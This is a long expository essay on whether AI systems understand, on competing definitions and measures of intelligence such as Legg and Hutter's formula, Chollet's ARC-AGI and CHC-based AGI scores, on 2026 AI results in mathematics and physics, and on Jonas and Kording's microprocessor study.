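# Do AI systems understand? Intelligence, emergence and how closely a machine would have to copy the brain

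## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine understands?

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems understand anything. The dispute predates these systems. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) begins with Descartes, who thought it inconceivable that a machine could give a meaningful answer to whatever anyone said to it. Large language models (LLMs) now seem to do that. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. People bring these models real questions in medicine, law and teaching, so the dispute has practical consequences.

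Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who gives a puzzling patient's symptoms to an AI model, receives an unusual diagnosis, and has to decide how far to trust it. The model could have produced the same text in different ways. If the diagnosis depends on how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together, she has some reason to act on it even though the case is new. If the model has only strung together words that tend to appear near each other in medical writing, the diagnosis may still be right, but she has little reason to expect it to be.

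People often treat three questions as one: whether present AI systems understand anything, whether any machine could, and whether such a machine would have to copy the processes of a brain. If today's LLMs understand, then a machine can understand without copying a brain, since LLMs resemble brains only loosely. But someone who denies that LLMs understand may still expect a later machine to do so, with or without a brain-like design. For example, the objection that LLMs learn from text alone would not apply to a robot with cameras or to a simulated brain.

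### Copying, simulating and really having

The word "copy" can mean several things. A simulation is any computer model that reproduces some aspect of a target system, as a weather model reproduces the movement of air and moisture. A behavioural simulation matches the target's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. For example, a digital piano plays back recordings of a grand piano, with no hammer striking a string. An emulation also reproduces the target's internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Software that runs old console games by working through the console's instructions one at a time is an emulation. The games play correctly even though the software leaves out the movement of electrons in the original chip.

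Instantiating a property means having it, rather than modelling something that has it. A lemon is sour, but a computer model of a lemon's chemistry is not, however exact. Some properties do carry over, since a calculator program really adds. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. People disagree about it because they disagree about whether understanding is more like sourness or more like addition.

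Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it consists of. Similarly, a device that keeps time is a clock whether it runs on a spring or a quartz crystal. Functionalists will usually grant that a machine could understand, but they may still require a good deal of internal organisation, because what a mental state does can include its effects on other inner states.

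Intelligence is, roughly, a general capacity to learn and solve new problems, though how to define it is part of the dispute. A person shows intelligence by picking up an unfamiliar card game after two hands, and then a quite different game just as fast. Capability is narrower and means success at a given kind of task, whatever produces that success. A pocket calculator is capable of dividing large numbers, but nobody infers from this that it could learn a card game.

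### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation, and replaces each with an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and adjusts that vector layer by layer based on the surrounding tokens, mainly through an operation called attention. In an example from Millière and Buckner, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets information about "class" flow into the vector for "it". After the last layer, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats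 on the longer text.

What the network computes depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit influences others. During training, the network is given existing text and assigns some probability P to the token that actually came next. The training program then computes a penalty, −log P, which is zero when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches 0. An optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions.

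Developers then train the same weights further, on examples of good responses and on human ratings of the model's answers. They also train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps before the answer. The weights stay fixed in use, but the product may add web search or other tools and feed the results back to the model as more text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the training objective from the deployed system, which is what the doctor consults.

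Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a model can't understand because it only predicts tokens. The argument leaves out the later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, whose objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing, but which has led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The comparison counters this argument against understanding in LLMs, but it isn't good evidence that they do understand. A simple objective can produce complicated inner workings, and only a study of trained models can show which workings they have. Lin also warns of the opposite mistake of taking a fluent style as a sign of beliefs and desires.

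### What understanding is, and what it isn't

To understand a subject is to grasp how its parts relate to one another, so that one can explain, predict and handle new cases. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) contrasts a new driver with a mechanic. The driver knows the rule that one should pull over if the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that circulating fluid keeps the engine cool and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, and so can work out which repair will help.

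Understanding takes more than knowledge. In *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, Wei (2026) discusses a child who is told that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows why the fire started but couldn't explain how wiring starts one. Understanding also comes in degrees, which philosophers typically don't say of knowledge. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around understands something about the orbit, but not enough for an astrophysics seminar. To answer yes or no about a machine, we therefore need a standard for how much understanding is enough. We also need to specify what is to be understood and which system we mean, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine understanding*. "Do LLMs understand language?" could be about word meanings or syntax, and about a bare network or one with internet access and a person guiding it.

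People often feel that they understand something, but the feeling is not a reliable guide to whether they do. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding also requires some kind of conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who has read that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball and a peppercorn. The person seems to gain something, and if the gain depends on conscious imagining, a machine without experience would miss it. Experience is more plausibly needed to understand another person's grief than to understand a thermostat, since it's hard to see how a mechanic's diagnosis depends on what it feels like to make it.

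Philosophers also disagree about what the grasp consists in. Queloz and Beckmann link each of the main accounts to a question the doctor could ask about the model.

- **Grasp of causes.** For James Woodward and Michael Strevens, among others, to understand something is to grasp what it depends on and what would happen if those factors changed. The doctor would ask whether the model's output shifts with the factors that make a difference to the disease.
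- **Ability to handle variations.** Alison Hills and Henk de Regt describe a cluster of abilities that show mastery of the reasons why something is so. Here the test is whether the model still succeeds when the case changes in its details or is new in some relevant way.
- **Grasp of connections.** On a view that goes back to Wittgenstein, understanding is seeing how the parts of a subject relate. The doctor would check whether the diagnosis agrees with the model's other answers about the disease's course, complications and treatment.
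- **Compression into a rule.** Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher tied understanding to bringing many facts under few principles, and Daniel Wilkenfeld later put the idea in terms of compression. The doctor would want to know whether the model has reduced its many cases to an underlying rule.

The compression account can be stated mathematically. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to store some data D as they stand, L(M) the bits needed to store a model M, and L(D|M) the bits needed to store whatever the model fails to predict. The model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D). Johannes Kepler's three laws compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records by exploiting regularities in how the planets move. But a stenographer who rewrote the records in shorthand would also compress them, by exploiting regularities in the notation, and would learn nothing about planets. Queloz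 and Beckmann conclude that compression accompanies understanding but is not the same thing, and that one has to ask which structure the compression exploits.

Two people can agree on all the facts about a system and still disagree about whether it understands. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², ignores air friction and gets 76%. If understanding is just the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. On a model-based account, understanding depends on what a system has inside, so EQUATION understands better because its formula represents how distance depends on time. On an ability-based account, understanding depends on performance, but EQUATION can still come out ahead if new cases count, since LOOK-UP fails on any time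 missing from its table. Success on new cases is part of understanding on the ability-based account, while on the model-based account it is evidence of what the system has inside.

### Where people stand

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) surveys the argument at the time of GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM. Until recently, AI researchers had generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Now one faction held that LLMs truly understood language and could reason in a general way, though not yet at a human level. The other held that predicting words had taught the models the form of language but not its meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" but has never felt a tickle.

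The survey also reports a 2022 poll of natural-language processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree and still think that no existing model understood anything.

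Mitchell and Krakauer themselves thought that the models of the time lacked the compact causal concepts people rely on, but they left open whether enormous systems of statistical correlations might amount to a new, nonhuman form of understanding. AI systems have since become much more capable. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and even that is no longer recent. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as "deeply divided", and better results could not end the disagreement because it is partly about what such results are evidence of.

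Queloz and Beckmann sort the current positions into three camps. "Anthropomorphisers" freely apply words like "understanding" to LLMs. "Deflationists" reject such words and prefer to talk about matrix multiplication or pattern-matching. "Indifferentists" think the question is pointless because, if the outputs are good, it doesn't matter how they came about. They remark that people more often practise this last view than defend it in print.

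Many people fit none of these neatly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Yildirim and Paul, who credit LLMs with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions, but not with grounded, conceptual understanding. Freeborn goes further in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), arguing that such systems often do understand, in that they contain internal models that track real regularities and support reliable prediction. He argues that they still generally fall short of the scientific ideal of understanding, partly because they only weakly unify what they cover.

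### Can the question be set aside?

Queloz and Beckmann argue that neither indifference nor deflation will help the doctor. If she avoids all talk of understanding and describes the model mathematically, her description is correct but applies equally to a sound diagnosis and a ludicrous one. If she calls it pattern-matching, she has to separate the pattern-matching that deserves trust from the kind that doesn't. The obvious way is to ask whether the patterns follow the real causal structure of the disease, which is already very close to the distinction between understanding and parroting.

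Checking the model's record instead would not be enough. A model can score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis while relying heavily on shortcuts, and her patient is unusual, which is why she consulted the model. A record on similar cases would help more, but which cases count as similar depends on what disease the patient has, and she doesn't know that yet. So she needs to know something about the process that produced the answer. Whatever she looks for there, whether sensitivity to causes, robustness or coherence, will match one of the philosophical accounts of understanding, so she will still be asking whether the model understands, even if she doesn't use the word.

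The main objection is that reliability is enough. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, argues that a person may justifiably believe an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, and that one can establish its reliability without examining how it works. Evidence of reliability includes technical performance, sound scientific practice and the scrutiny of an expert community. Scientists rely on microscopes on much the same basis, without needing the instrument to understand anything. Ortmann, in *Of Opaque Oracles*, makes a similar case about AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures.

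This is a stronger position than trusting a test score. Durán's example is a network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" with about 95% accuracy. Without examining the network's internals, he judges it unreliable because facial traits alone don't justify believing that someone is a criminal. Still, his verdict depends on whether the patterns the network uses have anything to do with criminality, which is close to the distinction that Queloz and Beckmann say nobody can avoid.

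The objection is hardest to sustain for unusual patients. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) apply the reliability view to people who decide with AI help, including clinicians. They concede that people can't tell from how well they and an AI have done together in the past which of the two to rely on in the current case. For routine work with a long record, such as reading thousands of similar scans, a doctor can probably leave understanding out of it. The argument that she can't is much stronger for a rare disease. Even then, it shows only that she needs to distinguish the trustworthy kind of processing from other kinds, not that any model has the trustworthy kind. Someone who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience could also accept every step of the argument and call that kind of processing something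 other than understanding.

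## What is intelligence, and how can it be measured in a machine?

The doctor with the rare case has no record of similar cases to go on, so it would help to know how well the model handles new kinds of problems. Most definitions of intelligence describe roughly this ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected many definitions in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), including "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" and Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

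Legg and Hutter point out that the definitions differ on whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult knows more, makes fewer mistakes and is more intelligent if intelligence is what someone can already do, but the child adapts quickly to new situations and may be ahead if it is the ability to gain new abilities. The choice of definition matters even more for machines, since developers can give a machine far more experience than any adult has had.

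### Success across all environments

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they model an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

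The universal intelligence of an agent is a weighted sum of its success in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
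- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit in the environment's description. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary IQ tests also favour people who follow it. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58.

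By this definition, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, since that program can learn a little in almost any environment. They leave open how well a person would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The formula doesn't refer to the agent's internal workings, so a machine wouldn't have to resemble a brain to score well.

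Nobody can compute Υ. Any program that describes μ gives an upper limit on K(μ), but finding the exact value requires proving that no shorter program describes μ, and so knowing what every shorter program eventually produces. Some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which ones, so in general one can't prove that a program is the shortest. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so any real test has to use a sample. Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test along these lines in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Legg and Hutter don't consider it a flaw that Υ can't be computed, since mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, even though no set of tests could check for every regularity.

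The weights are harder to defend. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in many environments, but not using Occam's razor to weight them. The simplest environments dominate the sum whether or not anyone cares about succeeding in them, and a complex one such as medicine counts for little. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer. Switching to another changes K(μ) by at most a constant number of bits, but a 10-bit change alters a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which could reverse the ranking of two agents.

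### Efficiency at learning

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can produce high skill at any task given unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it starts with), its experience and how far it has to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of learning divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that the learning needed. Chollet thinks we should compare a general AI with people and give it a similar set of basic knowledge to start from, and he doesn't claim that his measure is universal.

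He designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to test for this. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols and rely only on basic ideas, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide.

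The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions a player takes. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. If a typical person needs h actions to finish a level and an AI system needs a larger number, a, the system earns (h/a)² of the credit for that level. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) gives the example of a system that takes twice as many actions as a person and earns 25% of the credit. A system that takes ten times as many earns 1%.

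The test therefore covers only part of Chollet's definition. It measures how much experience of the new game a system needs, but not how much experience it already had. The designers try to make earlier experience irrelevant by inventing games unlike existing ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further worry that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

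### Tests from psychology

In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at spotting patterns. He called this tendency the general factor, or g, and some psychologists equate intelligence with g. Most modern IQ tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes as a hierarchy with g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

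Since g describes how scores vary together across a group of people, one can't find it by testing a single machine. One could test many machines and look for a common factor, but it might have a quite different cause from g in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that the abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in their pretraining, which has no obvious counterpart in people.

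Hendrycks and colleagues use the theory's list of abilities but not g. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and score a system on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it couldn't keep learning from its conversations. Users get around this by pasting in whole documents or codebases each time, which the researchers think hides the weakness without fixing it.

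Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth and admit that other weights would be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia that severely limits what it can do. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* mainly objects to averaging because a high average can hide a severe deficit in one ability, which in people usually impairs the rest. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero. The 57% is also out of date as a guide to current AI, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues listed no later score on their website.

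### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems learn an unfamiliar board game, and each ends up winning 90% of its games. System A reaches that level after ten practice games and System B after ten million.

A psychometric test that included the game would give both systems the same mark for it. Hendrycks and colleagues' list also gives 1% for adapting to feedback and 10% for storing new information, and A might do better on those if its quick learning carried over. Otherwise the two systems would tie, because most of the list covers what a system can do on the day of the test. One game isn't enough to estimate g, which takes many kinds of test.

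Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the result depends on when the test starts. Suppose the environment lasts 20 million games and each win earns an equal share of a total reward of 1. If both systems start as novices, A collects about 0.9, and B, if it wins half its games while learning, collects 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, so A ranks higher. But if B's developers finish training it before the test starts, both systems collect about 0.9. Either way, this is only one of infinitely many environments, and B could score higher overall if it learned something in its ten million games that helps in the others.

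If A and B began with the same knowledge, A is far ahead on Chollet's definition, because it reached the same skill with a millionth of the experience. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell similarly distinguish capability from intelligence. But if A had already played ten million very similar games, its total would be 10,000,010 games against B's 10,000,000, and the two would be about equally efficient. An LLM that picks up a task from ten examples in its prompt is more like this second version of A, because it has already trained on trillions of words. To calculate its efficiency, we would have to decide how much of that text was relevant experience, and there is no agreed way to do that.

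### Where machines stand in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by an internal Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and operators move the points of a space around in a regular way. A spinning globe's axis stays where it is, and mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space must likewise keep some smaller part of the space within itself, until Claude constructed one that doesn't. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checkable version, which passed three proof checkers and states the original problem correctly.

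OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous limit was 240. Claude has also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the primes that had been open for more than 160 years. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines of code long and that six checkers have accepted it.

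New results like these are better evidence of problem-solving than exam scores, since the answers can't have been in the training data. But the results have to be checked to make sure they are new. According to Novaknown, the mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 of them turned out to be in earlier papers.

How well AI models do in theoretical physics depends on the test. For *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues wrote 50 previously unpublished research-level problems, and GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49. Removing web search made little difference to the agents they tested, which suggests that the models had memorised much of the literature. *PHYRD* (2026), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, reports much lower scores. They graded the steps of each derivation, and in 43 problems they changed the theoretical conditions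 behind a published result and asked what would follow. Without outside help, the five models they tested solved between 18.6% and 74.4% of these, and conceptual errors persisted even when the models had tools. Chandra and colleagues also remark that AI agents, though skilled at solving problems, have not yet led any breakthrough in the field.

Some physicists have set their own challenges for AI. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist, wanted to see AI succeed at something he knew from experience to be hard, so he challenged AI companies to solve a problem from his old subfield. His *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) describes how Claude met the challenge about a month later with an extremely long calculation in particle theory.

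METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

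The trade press has also reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unknown tasks. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, each obtained with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the test's games). With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra scored 62.7%. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI quotes the higher score and mentions the changed settings in a footnote.

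Either score is a large increase from March 2026, when the best AI systems scored below 1%. With the second harness and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. By late November, ARC Prize listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Not all current models do this well, though. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3.

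### Do these results show intelligence?

Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but the case that Astra is intelligent is also strong on other definitions. Its success in mathematics, physics, software and unfamiliar games is the kind of evidence that Legg and Hutter's informal definition calls for, and its ability to learn new games in fewer moves than people need is close to what Chollet had in mind.

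ARC Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI, because its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work.

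In an interview titled *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher of mind Tim Crane argues that intelligence is not a single thing that can be measured. He says it is an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. We use it to judge how well someone carries out a cognitive task, and the standard varies with the context. Someone who reasons poorly about logic may have great insight into other people, and we call that intelligence too. On this view, researchers can study people's various cognitive capacities, but there is no general nature of intelligence for them to discover and build into a computer. Crane also denies that there is a single scale with a bacterium at the bottom and a famous philosopher at the top, and he concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

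Crane seems right that any single score depends on somebody's choice of weights, but some comparisons hold whatever the weights. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and equalled it on the other three, so it ranks higher under any weighting that gives every ability some weight. Whether GPT-5 ranks above an ordinary person does depend on the weights, because the model knows more facts but the person can remember what happened last week. Superintelligence, in the sense that Hendrycks and colleagues take from Nick Bostrom, means greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, which can be judged domain by domain without a single scale.

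A defender of IQ tests could add that g is a discovery, since scores on different tests might have turned out to be unrelated. This is a fair reply for people, but a weaker one for machines, whose abilities are so uneven that a high score on one test is a poor guide to how they will do on another.

Crane has another reason for doubting machine intelligence. He thinks AI systems have no minds, because nothing in their design supports a single point of view, and if they don't think, they have no thinking to judge as intelligent. This argument is about minds, so it would apply even if intelligence did have a single scale.

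Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to how machine intelligence is measured. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through nonhuman mechanisms. She argues that researchers should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals, who also can't explain how they reach an answer. She mentions Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. Hans was picking up unconscious cues from his questioners, and he failed when they didn't know the answer.

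AI tests can contain hidden cues as well. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on the older grid puzzles, the model's written reasoning matched the numbers in the grids to the right colours, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or give a colour code. The testers took this as strong evidence that the training data had included a lot of ARC material. In computer security, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software vulnerabilities, but 39% on a version that OpenAI built with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. OpenAI made that version because it suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the results, though the newer ones may simply be harder to exploit.

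Poor measurement can also make machines look worse than they are. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts re-grade models' answers and found that some evaluations were broken and that models were already close to the maximum score on some leading benchmarks. Some answers that Chandra and colleagues first marked wrong were right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions.

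The new mathematics is the best reply to Mitchell. Nobody could have cued Claude to the answer to the invariant subspace problem, since nobody knew it, and style doesn't affect a proof checker. Mitchell's criticism still applies to what people infer from such a success. The proof shows that Claude could solve that problem, but not how well the same model will do with the doctor's patient. To find that out, the doctor would need tests on cases that differ from familiar ones in controlled ways, which is how psychologists found out what Clever Hans was doing.

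## If natural intelligence is poorly understood, what can we say about machines?

Psychologists worked out what Clever Hans was doing without a theory of intelligence, and they still don't agree on one. People draw different conclusions about machines from this lack of an agreed theory. Some argue that if we can't say what intelligence is, we aren't justified in attributing it to a computer, while others use the same reasoning to argue that we aren't justified in denying it. Still others think the missing theory doesn't matter much, because people often build things before they understand them, as they did with aeroplanes.

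### Arguing from ignorance

People can know that a thing has some property without having a theory of that property. They could tell that milk had gone sour long before anyone knew about bacteria. The argument that we can't attribute intelligence to machines because we poorly understand natural intelligence tacitly assumes the opposite. If that assumption were true, we couldn't call each other intelligent either, since we have no theory of human intelligence.

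A weaker version of the argument is sound. Without a theory of intelligence, we judge it by signs we have learned to trust in people, such as right answers and good explanations. The same signs might appear without intelligence in something built very differently, as Hans's right answers appeared without arithmetic. This is a good reason to check the signs carefully, but it doesn't show that machines lack intelligence.

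The argument against denying that machines are intelligent also relies on our poor understanding of natural intelligence, and it would apply even to a doorbell. We can rule out the doorbell because it can't learn or solve new problems, and nearly every definition of intelligence requires something of the kind. Our ignorance makes denial difficult only in less obvious cases.

Some confident denials that AI systems understand go further than the evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb says of AI systems that "They do not understand anything", whereas a maggot knows things about the world "in a way that no computer does". The article gives plenty of evidence that brains and artificial networks differ. For example, a maggot neuron that detects stretching has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and fires faster the further the body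 stretches. But such differences show that computers know nothing only if knowledge depends on them, and we lack the theory that would establish this. In the same article, the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as "discovering new routes to intelligence", which assumes that knowledge doesn't depend on those differences.

*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) argues that machines would need a new kind of computing to replicate us, because neurons do more than transistors and because mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of computers. Neither reason seems sufficient. Many transistors together can do what one can't, and according to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron, which is a lot but not impossible. When one set of axioms can't prove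 a theorem, mathematicians prove it by adopting stronger axioms, which a computer can also use.

Our ignorance of how people think may also bias us towards denying that machines do. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, argues that most people picture the mind as a conscious observer watching its own thoughts, and that this picture is wrong even about people. We already apply to machines some words that once described only people and animals, as when we say that a forklift lifts things. If Masley is right, the lack of an inner observer is a poor reason to deny that machines think. We would still need evidence that a model has whatever human thinking consists of.

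The comparison with flight is stronger. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, before engineers had a usable theory of how wings produce lift. They tested as many as 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel and used the measurements to design their aircraft, which didn't flap its wings. Evolution is an even better example, since it produced human intelligence before anyone existed who could try to understand it. So it is possible to make something intelligent without a theory of intelligence. But it is hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded, whereas everyone watching the Wrights could see whether their aircraft had left the ground.

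### Testing neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data about the brain would be likely to fill the gap. They used a device that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers and games consoles. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two stored numbers, for example) and moves on to the next. Other researchers had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record everything that happened inside. They ran the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated each game as an animal behaviour, and analysed the recordings as neuroscientists would.

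Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any one of 186 stopped only one game. These 186 transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and have no special connection with any game, but someone looking only at these results could easily conclude that some of them are Donkey Kong transistors.

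Other methods also gave plausible results that were misleading or shallow. Some transistors' switching rates closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. The average activity of small regions had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions found some real connections and missed others. When Jonas and Kording reduced all the activity to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they fall far short of showing that the chip fetches and executes instructions.

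Even complete data about a system's parts may not reveal what the system is doing. Jonas and Kording could record every wire in a chip, but someone looking at those wires would see only switches, even while the chip ran Donkey Kong. Developers can likewise record every number inside an LLM, and seeing only multiplication there doesn't show that the model understands nothing.

The obvious objection is that a chip is not a brain, which has hundreds of types of neuron, works on many things in parallel and can reorganise itself after damage. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that engineers can describe a chip as a hierarchy of modules, but nobody knows whether a brain can be described that way. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be careful about generalising, but point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It is small, has one type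 of transistor and does exactly the same thing every time, so if a method fails on the chip, we need another reason to trust it on a brain.

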